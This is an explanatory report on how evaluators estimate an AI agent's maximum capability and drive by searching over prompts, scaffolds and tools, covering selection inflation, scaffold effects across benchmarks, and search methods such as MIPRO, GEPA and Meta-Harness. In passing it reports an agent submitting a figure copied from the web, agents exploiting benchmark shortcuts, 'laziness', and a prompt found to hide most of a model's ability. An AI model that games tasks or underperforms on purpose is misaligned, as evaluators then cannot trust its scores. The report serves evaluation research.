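# Best-Prompt and Best-Scaffold Search as an Estimate of an AI Agent's Maximum Capability and Drive

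## What the best score found does and does not measure

An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools so it can work through a task in many steps. Its score on a test depends on both the model and its set-up, meaning the instructions, software and anything else the evaluator puts around the model. Changing the set-up can turn a failure into a success even though the model stays the same. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore try many set-ups, score each one and report the best result. They use this result to judge, for instance, whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. Evaluators can also use the same procedure to find out how hard they can make a model try.

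### The parts of an agent

An agent that checks published research might be given a study's code and data and asked to run the code and report one number from the results. The model is the trained network, whose weights stay fixed during the test. The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do and how to do it. The tools are what the agent can operate, such as a command line or a program that reads values off a chart. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software that connects these parts. It passes the prompt to the model, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the output, selects which earlier steps to keep when the record grows too long, and ends the run when the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write) is used up. A configuration is one complete choice of prompt, scaffold, tools and settings for a fixed model.

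*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that one scaffold may accept a slightly malformed command that another rejects, and that a provider's content filter may block a request before the model has produced anything. An evaluator who looks only at final answers will record both events as failures of the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim made without describing how the testers set up the model is only a claim about a testing configuration.

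Elicitation means bringing out a model's capabilities after training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts several techniques as elicitation, including prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, scaffolds, and generating several answers and choosing the best. According to the protocol, the gains can match those from using five to twenty times as much training compute. Some evaluators also retrain the model slightly, but the searches discussed here mostly change the configuration and leave the weights alone.

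Capability is what a model can do in a configuration that suits it. Drive is how far an agent uses its abilities to pursue the goal it was given. The research literature calls this goal-directedness, and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

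### Why one low score is ambiguous

Suppose the research-checking agent gets the right number for 30 of 100 studies. The score doesn't show why it failed on the other 70. The model may be unable to do them, or it may be able to but stop too early, for example by guessing after one failed command. The configuration may also have kept it from succeeding, which is under-elicitation.

The cause of a single failure can be hard to identify even with the full record. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran several models on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of such research-checking tasks. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, found its input folder empty because the links to the data were broken. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the study's published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. In two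 other scaffolds, the same model hit a software crash on this task, found the cause, changed one setting and finished correctly, so inability is a poor explanation for the failure. The broken links suggest a configuration fault, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also found wrong links on this task in CORE-Agent, replaced them and passed. The way GPT-5.4 approached the task in that scaffold therefore contributed too.

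METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published guidelines for sorting such failures. It calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it everywhere. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, "laziness" (doing part of the work and suggesting that someone else finish it), and giving up with most of the token budget unused. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. But METR acknowledges that an inadequate scaffold may cause these too, so the label does not prove that the model is incapable of the task. METR calls the scheme informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

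Low drive is easier to detect when the evaluator can test the ability by itself. Everitt and colleagues gave models simulated blocks and a noisy measuring tool. Most models did reasonably well when asked only for the height of one block, since repeated measurements average out the noise. When they were asked to build the tallest tower, which requires the same measuring, they often took too few measurements and judged the heights much worse. An evaluator who saw only the tower scores would have concluded that the models could not measure the blocks accurately.

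Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. The paper also notes that one success does not establish a capacity, which is a reason to average results over many tasks.

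### Two errors of opposite sign

For a fixed model, the true score S(c) of a configuration c is the average score it would get over an unlimited supply of tasks of the same kind, with every task run many times. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write S(c) as an expectation over two sources of chance, which task comes up and what course the agent takes on it. Evaluators don't observe S(c), only a measured score, Ŝ(c), which is the average over the tasks they run. For a configuration chosen in advance, Ŝ(c) equals S(c) on average.

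The quantity sought is the ceiling, M. To define it one has to state a set of configurations and a budget that each run may use. M is then the highest true score that any configuration in the set reaches within the budget. A search tries some members of the set and keeps the one with the highest measured score. Call this winner w. Subtracting S(w) and adding it back splits the error of the reported figure in two:

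Ŝ(w) − M = [Ŝ(w) − S(w)] − [M − S(w)]

The difference Ŝ(w) − S(w) is the selection inflation. It is positive on average because a configuration that was lucky with its tasks is more likely to win, but it can be negative in any one search. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for the top entry of a public leaderboard and estimates it at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. The difference M − S(w) is the search shortfall, which is never negative because M is the maximum over a set that includes w. The derivation does not depend on what the score measures, so it also holds when S(c) measures drive.

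Suppose the ceiling is 70 and the winner has a true score of 60 but a measured score of 66. The measured score is inflated by 6 points, but the true score is 10 points below the ceiling, so the reported score underestimates the ceiling by 4 points. If the true score were 62 and the measured score 70, the two errors would both be 8 points and would cancel, making the report correct by accident. If the true score were 68 and the measured score 75, the report would be 5 points too high.

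The evaluator can remove the inflation by scoring the winner again on a held-out set of tasks that played no part in the search. In the first example, this lowers the score from 66 to about 60, which is further from the ceiling. The correction is still worth making because the new score measures the performance of a configuration that exists. The uncorrected score was closer to the ceiling only because the inflation partly offset the search's shortfall, and the evaluator could not have known it was closer without knowing that M is 70.

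*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that a reported best score tends to blur. The first is which candidate looked best on the tasks used in the search, and the second is what performance to expect on fresh tasks if somebody reruns the search with the same budget B and uses whatever configuration it returns. The paper calls this expected performance θ(B). In this report's terms, M − θ(B) is the average search shortfall at budget B. Fresh tasks are enough to estimate θ(B) but not M, because M also depends on configurations that nobody has tried.

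### A lower bound on the ceiling

One configuration with a true score of 60 is enough to show that the ceiling, M, is at least 60, but showing that M is at most 60 would require ruling out a higher score for every other configuration in the set. The winner's true score is therefore a lower bound on M, however crude the search was. The winner's score on held-out tasks, minus a margin for sampling error, is a usable estimate of that bound, but its score on the search tasks can exceed M, as in the case of a score of 75 against a ceiling of 70.

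A success proves that the model can do the task, provided the grading is right and the agent did the work. In an earlier version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks with shortcuts that an agent could exploit, and another 15 with errors such as wrong reference answers. An agent that copies a number from a results file left in the folder has not shown that it can reproduce a study.

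A low score is much weaker evidence of an agent's maximum capability than a high score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory-handling flaws in software. With a new scaffold from another project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt, so treating 5% as its limit would have underestimated it by at least 66 percentage points. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot give upper bounds because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. METR likewise presents the results of its study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as reasonable lower bounds, as Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. To treat the best score found as an upper bound, an evaluator needs further assumptions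 about the search and the configurations it left out.

The stated set and budget matter here too, because without limits the set would include a prompt that contains all the answers, and the ceiling would be trivial. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is complete. The paper sets the limit at the effort that a motivated bad actor would put in, and METR sets it at "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Both limits leave room for judgement, but evidence can at least bear on a claim about every configuration that a small criminal group could build in a month, which is hardly possible for a claim about every conceivable configuration.

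### Three maxima that share a name

Evaluators may use a model's "best" performance to mean any of three quantities. The ceiling M is the highest average score that any single configuration achieves across all tasks. The per-task maximum takes the best configuration's score on each task, then averages those scores. The third, pass@k, uses one configuration and counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt score. If attempts are independent and each solves a task with probability p, that task adds 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to the expected number of tasks solved.

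Suppose configuration A always solves the first half of a benchmark's tasks and never the second, while B does the opposite. The best single configuration scores 50%, but choosing the right one for each task gives 100%. Retrying with the same configuration doesn't help, because it fails the same tasks every time. If A and B instead each solved every task half of the time, each would still average 50%, but retrying could raise the score and choosing between them for each task would not.

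| | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each task | Ten attempts with one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B always solve opposite halves | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A and B each solve any task half of the time | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

Computer scientists who study algorithm selection have long had names for two of these quantities. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) calls the algorithm with the best average performance the single-best solver, and a selector that always picks the best algorithm for each problem the virtual best solver, or oracle. On average, the oracle does at least as well as the single-best solver, and the two are equal only if one algorithm is at least as good as every other on every problem.

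*Composing Task-specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives* (2026) proves a version of this for scaffolds built from optional parts, assuming that each part helps on some tasks and harms on others. Suppose a part adds 10 points on 60% of tasks and subtracts 5 on the rest. Using it on every task gains 6 points on average and loses 2, for a net gain of 4. Using it only where it helps gains 6. The best fixed scaffold therefore scores 2 points lower, which is the smaller of the average gain and the average loss. The total gap is the sum of these smaller amounts over all the parts.

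Real agents show the same pattern. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared two scaffolds, Codex and OpenCode, around one DeepSeek model on 274 tasks. Their mean scores differed by 0.57 points. Both earned full credit on 49 tasks, only Codex did on 25, and only OpenCode did on 31. Together they therefore earned full credit on 25 more tasks than OpenCode, the better of the two, did by itself, a gain of 9.12 percentage points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared more scaffolds and models and also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

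On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues obtained 82.1% with Opus 4.5 in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The best single scaffold for that model reached 89.7%, and an oracle that picked the best of three scaffolds for each task would have reached 100%. Luck probably inflated the oracle's score somewhat, because it selects the best result on each task from only one run per scaffold. If three configurations each had a 50% chance of solving any task, one run of each would on average yield at least one success on 87.5% of tasks, even though no configuration's true success rate on any task is above 50%.

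The configuration that scores highest can depend on how the maximum is defined. Kim and colleagues ran candidate scaffolds from one search 128 times on each of 300 questions, and the candidate with the highest pass@1 was not the one with the highest pass@128.

The relevant figure depends on what the model's user can check. Someone attacking a computer system can see whether an attempt worked and try again, so pass@k describes their prospects better than pass@1 does. In the test that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo went from 71% to 100% when given several attempts, but someone who must act on the first answer can't benefit from the extra attempts. Only someone who can tell beforehand which configuration suits each task can reach the per-task maximum. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) explains that this requires tasks to have informative features that take little computation to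 obtain.

An evaluator can also build the choice between A and B into the scaffold. A scaffold that runs A, checks the answer, and runs B if the check fails is a single configuration. In the example where A and B solve opposite halves of the tasks, this scaffold scores 100% if the check is reliable. The ceiling in that example is therefore 50% or 100%, depending on whether the stated set includes this scaffold and the budget per task covers both runs.

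## How much prompts, scaffolds and tools change an agent's score

Searching for a good configuration is worthwhile only if configurations score differently. Researchers measure the difference by changing the scaffold, prompt or tools while keeping the model and tasks fixed. The published gaps range from less than 1 percentage point to nearly 48. Some of that range comes from noise and from comparisons that changed more than one thing at once.

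### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace registered the hypotheses and design of one such comparison before collecting any data. It used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from strongest to weakest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with reasoning modes off. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds.

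The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles: the planner proposes steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a new prompt and carries it out.

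Starace predicted that the scaffold would move at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points, and Haiku's moved by 25. Starace also predicted that the three frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would show smaller gaps between scaffolds than Sonnet and Haiku. This was wrong, as Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% on Level 2 in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. Another prediction was that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. On Level 2 it beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the three Anthropic models, while the small gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could have been chance. On Level 1 only Sonnet clearly gained. The last prediction was that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. It didn't, but only 16 questions had them, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly in ReAct.

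These figures leave out 314 runs, all in the two planning scaffolds, that ended after Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code the software couldn't handle. Counting them as failures cuts Opus's Level 2 gap from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out could overstate the gap if the error occurred more often on hard questions.

The tools are a bigger problem. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, whereas the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct changes the tools as well as the loop. Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one. The counts of correct answers that Starace published make it possible to work out both gaps, here in percentage points:

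| Model | Level 1, all three scaffolds | Level 1, the two with the same tools | Level 2, all three scaffolds | Level 2, the two with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Opus's 28-point gap falls to 1 point when the scaffolds use the same tools. The different tools may have caused most of the gap, or both planning scaffolds may have helped Opus equally; the experiment doesn't show which. Haiku's gap doesn't fall at all, because Haiku did badly whenever it had to carry out a plan written in advance. With the same tools, the weakest model is therefore the most sensitive to the scaffold, which is closer to Starace's original prediction than the headline result is. The pattern isn't consistent across all the models, since Gemini's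 gap on Level 2 is 11 points and Sonnet's is 3.

With all three scaffolds included, every model's gap is larger on the harder Level 2 tasks than on Level 1, though only by a point for Haiku. Opus scored between 81% and 84% on Level 1 in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise its score.

### Larger comparisons, and noisier ones

*Harness-Bench* ran seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating business records, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in a scaffold called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose. No scaffold was best for all ten models.

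*Harness-Bench* ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once, so luck probably widened these gaps. Even if seven scaffolds were equally good and their errors independent, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 2.7 standard errors on average.

With few tasks, random variation between runs can hide the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds with three models on 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. The choice of scaffold changed each model's score by 20 to 27 points, which is only three or four tasks. Rerunning one model in an identical configuration changed its score from 73% to 87%. The differences between scaffolds may not be pure noise, because ReAct came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last for all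 three models about one time in sixteen.

The largest gaps come from coding. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, the agent receives a report of a problem in a real software project and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which is public and runs many of its models in more than one scaffold. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in the specialised SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% in HAL's general-purpose one. The scores of OpenAI's o4-mini in the same two scaffolds differed by nearly 48 percentage points.

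On SWE-bench Pro, another version of the benchmark, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. The SWE-bench Pro figures fit that conclusion, but the comparison somewhat favors it, because leading models are bound to have similar scores and the scaffolds weren't selected for similarity.

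Few studies change only the tools or only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite two cases of changing the tools. Adding a search assistant to otherwise identical software raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. The company Vercel raised an agent's score on its tasks from 80% to 100% by cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2. A search that only adds tools would miss the second kind of improvement.

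*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three hand-designed prompting strategies with GPT-5-mini: reasoning step by step, stating a general principle before answering, and criticising and revising a first attempt. Their average scores over thirteen sets of tasks in coding, data science, mathematics and app use ranged only from 59.3 to 60.1. The averages for automated methods that rewrite prompts or whole scaffolds ranged from 55.6 to 66.2. Sensible ways of telling a model how to reason may therefore produce similar average scores, but the results provide little evidence about prompts meant to change how hard it tries.

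### Different scaffolds solve different tasks

As on CORE-Bench, coding scaffolds differ in which tasks they solve as well as how many. Hao and colleagues compared five of the best open-source coding scaffolds on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o. The best solved 147 issues, or 49%, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. The five had only 52 solved issues in common. Together they solved 184, or 61%, including 37 that the best scaffold missed. Choosing the right scaffold for each issue would therefore have raised the score 12 points above that of the best single scaffold, almost as much as the 15-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

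Hao and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so luck probably accounts for some of the 37, but there is good reason to think much of the gap is real. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* fitted a statistical model to nearly 30,000 runs from HAL, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, to look for tasks that go unusually well or badly in a particular scaffold across several models. Luck in single runs wouldn't produce that pattern. The analysis gave an 84% probability that this kind of variation is larger than the variation from tasks that suit one model better than another whatever the scaffold.

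Some of the causes are also mundane. Hao and colleagues found that some agents saved their code changes to the project's history before submitting, so the grader received an empty file. Adding a check just before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. Without that check, an agent would fail the same kind of task again on a rerun.

An evaluator who finds such differences after the fact can't count on turning them into a better score. *Harness-Bench* picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and then tested the choices on other tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the mean score almost unchanged. The result doesn't contradict the 12 points in *ReCreate*, because *Harness-Bench* chose a scaffold for each model and not for each task.

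### Do scaffolds change the ranking of models?

If a better scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, evaluators could still trust the order of the models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to support relying on rankings. Across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, it reports that rankings remain stable under a new scaffold while predictions of absolute scores get worse. The correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.92, but the predictions explained only 65% of the variance in scores.

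By contrast, *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the scaffold could change how models ranked in HAL's results for 18 models. On GAIA, two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of keeping their order in another scaffold, where 50% would mean the two rankings were unrelated. Rankings held up well on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. On CORE-Bench, the ranking in Claude Code was roughly the reverse of the one in CORE-Agent, but the Claude Code results came from Claude models, and a ranking of a few similar models can easily change.

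The two studies mostly answer different questions. To make benchmarks cheaper to run, Ndzomga tested whether an agent's results on a subset of tasks predict its rank on the full benchmark. For the test on new scaffolds, Ndzomga chose the subset using other scaffolds, but the agent still ran those tasks in its own scaffold. A high correlation therefore shows that the subset ranks agents much as the full benchmark does. It doesn't show that a model keeps its rank in another scaffold, which Gundlach and colleagues measured.

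*Agent Evaluation Reliability* also addresses this second question and finds that the answer depends on the benchmark. It estimates how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds match, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates run from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench. The Online Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58, because HAL used only two scaffolds there. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the benchmarks.

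Gundlach and colleagues also claim that scaffolds explain more of the variation in HAL's scores than models do. They first account for the benchmark and the price of each run, then check whether adding the scaffold or the model improves the fit more. But better models tend to cost more, so adjusting for price probably also removes part of the difference between models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which doesn't adjust for price, finds about a 50% chance that scores vary more between models than between scaffolds.

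The adjustment makes more sense for judging value for money, which interests Gundlach and colleagues most. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of HAL's general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They caution that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that a different baseline would have given different gains.

### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffold?

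Early evidence suggested that scaffolds might not matter much. In a 2024 study, METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks using four successive versions of METR's own scaffold. The simplest offered two tools. The most elaborate offered many more and chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, with a margin of about 6 points on each figure, so the increase was not statistically significant. By comparison, OpenAI's training after the initial phase had raised GPT-4's success rate in the simple scaffold from 5% to 30%. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

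A year later, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reported a much larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, in the paper's deliberately simple scaffold, and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The higher score was the best result from many teams competing on one benchmark, whereas METR had tried a handful of its own designs. Top leaderboard scaffolds also often include instructions written for the benchmark and use more computation. The two studies therefore differ in how hard people had searched for a good scaffold, as well as in the model.

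Pimpale and colleagues used these results to forecast scores of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one for January 2026, a difference of 33 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists 76.8% for Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and a developer-reported 80.0% for a GPT-5 variant. If these are SWE-bench Verified scores, as the models and scaffolds suggest, the forecast was far too low for simple scaffolds and somewhat too high for the best ones. In the survey, developers' own results are only 2 to 7 points above the best open-source results for models of the same generation. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored models trained to reason at length before answering, which were new at the time.

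The survey's older figures show the same pattern. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Gaps in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%, but the effect of scaffolds was also smaller for Opus when measured as odds (tasks solved divided by tasks not solved). Compared with the worst scaffold, the best more than doubled the odds for the two older models and raised them by about a quarter for Opus. The Opus range is weak evidence of a trend, though, because it combines two models and covers only three scaffolds.

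*Harness-Bench* found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the ten models, or −0.67 without Qwen. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a scaffold that works badly with a model lowers its average and widens its spread. The pattern also did not hold for the share of tasks that earned full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and its mean score was among the steadier ones across scaffolds, but its share of tasks with full credit differed by 9 points between scaffolds.

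Many strong models also have large gaps between scaffolds. Sonnet 4.5's score halved in HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action, and Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro when it moved to Claude Code. The studies fit together best if the gap depends on both how strong the model is and how hard the tasks are for it. Where a model already solves most tasks, as Opus did on GAIA's first level, any competent scaffold gives about the same result. On tasks the model often fails, its score in one scaffold may be far below its maximum, and tests of maximum capability usually focus on these tasks.

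## How the search for a better prompt or scaffold is carried out

An evaluator searching for a better configuration fixes the model, decides which parts of the set-up may change, and picks tasks for scoring. A person or a program then proposes candidates, scores them, and keeps and revises the promising ones until the budget runs out or further changes no longer seem worth trying. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) describes two obstacles to automating this. First, there are too many possible prompts to try more than a few, so the proposals have to be good. Second, an agent that calls the model many times gets only one score at the end, which doesn't show which of its prompts needs changing.

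### Searching by hand

METR's 2024 guidelines describe a search that people carry out by studying the agent's failures. The guidelines assume one set of tasks for development and another held out for the final score. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model at least lightly to follow instructions and use tools, then putting it in the best available scaffold. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. An evaluator with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever scores highest.

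Next the evaluator reads the failed runs and sorts the causes into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may use up its token budget before it finishes, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks. To count as spurious, a bad habit should be one that an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct. It should also err in the same direction each time, as when an agent always underestimates how hard tasks are.

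The evaluator repairs every spurious failure, even one that first appears on the held-out tasks. METR allows the evaluator to fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the task as a success. For real failures, the evaluator tries in good faith to fix them on the working tasks but lets any that remain on the held-out tasks stand. The evaluator can either repair tradeoffs in the same way as spurious failures, or fix at least the five most important on the working tasks and accept the rest.

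The evaluator repeats this cycle of reading and repairing until they have dealt with all the spurious failures on the working tasks and addressed every major type of failure. Because that might never happen, METR lets the evaluator stop earlier if they have addressed the top five causes of failure and new types keep emerging. The number five, like the categories, is METR's informed guess.

When an evaluator counts a failed run as a success, the final score includes a prediction that the agent would have succeeded with a working configuration. Rerunning the task with that configuration would test the prediction. The credited score may be closer to the agent's maximum, but it is no longer a demonstrated lower bound.

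The method also mainly finds improvements that failed runs point to. Someone reading the records will see that the agent gave up early or misread a tool's output, but may never learn that a very different scaffold would have done better. METR acknowledges this limit, noting that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week.

### Searching over prompts

Much automated prompt search runs in DSPy, a programming framework introduced in *DSPy* (2023). The developer writes the agent as a program made of several model calls, and an optimizer fills in the prompt for each call. The simplest optimizer is a random search over worked examples. It runs the program on training tasks, keeps the runs that score well, and saves each call's input and output as an example for that call's prompt. It then draws random sets of these examples, scores the program with each set,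 and returns the best.

In this search the model usually writes its own examples, although Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had the stronger GPT-4o write them for two difficult benchmarks. The only feedback is the score, and a bad score for one set of examples doesn't affect which set is drawn next. The search doesn't change the instructions, and it gets no example from a task that the example-writing model never solves.

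Even so, the random search did well in Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, a small model. On a heart disease prediction task, it raised accuracy from 26.8% to 79.2%, while a search that rewrote only the instructions ended at 25.8%. Instructions mattered more on a set of questions with special rules for how to write names, dates and places. The score there rose from 6% to 10.4% with better examples, to 14.6% with better instructions and to 23.3% with both.

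MIPRO, the algorithm that produced the 23.3%, searches over examples and instructions together. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes MIPROv2, its successor in DSPy, the same way. MIPRO first collects sets of worked examples in the way just described. A second language model (GPT-3.5 in most of the tests) then writes several instructions for each step, based on summaries of the data and the program and some successful runs. MIPRO scores one combination of instructions and examples at a time on a small random batch of tasks. After each score, it updates a statistical model of which instructions and examples go with high scores, and uses the model to pick the next combination. Every so often, it takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the whole training set. It finally selects the combination with the highest full score.

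MIPRO's second model writes all the instructions before this scoring begins. If none of them includes a rule that the task depends on, the search can't add that rule later, however many combinations it tries. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their optimizers are poor at inferring the rules of a complex task unless a person has written them into the starting prompt.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses a language model to rewrite prompts during the search (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Each round starts by running an existing candidate on a few tasks. The language model then reads the current prompt, the record of each run, the scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler error message. It looks for what went wrong and revises the prompt for one step. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to the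 pool of candidates. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score.

A search that always revises the current best candidate easily gets stuck on small variations of one idea. GEPA therefore keeps candidates that have the top score on at least one task, even if their average is poor. It picks which one to revise at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. In tests with the small model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the four best.

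Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2. GEPA used most of its runs to compare candidates rather than to learn from failures. A variant that also merges prompts from different branches of the search added another point for GPT-4.1 Mini. But with the same variant, Qwen3 8B scored 28.2% on a test of following instructions, down from 36.9% before any search.

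Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding low scores. It found an instruction padded with trivia about honey and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. With this instruction, the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A prompt can therefore hide most of an ability even if it contains no false statements and no instruction to hold back.

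### Searching over scaffold code

Prompt search leaves most of an agent unchanged. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven scaffolds, most of them for coding, and divided them into seven parts: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and ways for users to add features. The prompt belongs to only one of these, the connection to the model. The paper also cites an experiment in which changes to tools, memory and middleware (code that runs between the other parts) accounted for the improvement, while the new system prompt did not help by itself.

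*Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a comparison on software repair, app use and command-line work, all using GPT-5 mini. GEPA raised the average score from 33.2% to 34.6%, and Meta-Harness, which searches over the whole scaffold, raised it to 39.5%. The paper's own method, which links each change to the evidence behind it, reached 44.6% from nearly the same starting score. GEPA's much larger gains elsewhere came mostly from short programs with a few model calls, where the prompts determine more of the program's behavior.

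In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) leave nearly all the decisions to a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The search begins with a few existing scaffolds and a folder that holds the code, scores and run records of each. In every round, the agent looks through the folder, decides what to change and writes new scaffolds. A separate program checks that they run, scores them and adds the results to the folder. The agent follows no set rule for choosing which earlier scaffold to build on. A typical search takes a few hours and tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

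The third round of one search shows how this works. The search used tasks from TerminalBench-2, where an agent has to complete long jobs at a command line, and started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong open-source scaffold. Each of the first two rounds had produced a scaffold that combined fixes for suspected software faults with a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself. These two scaffolds scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below Terminus-KIRA.

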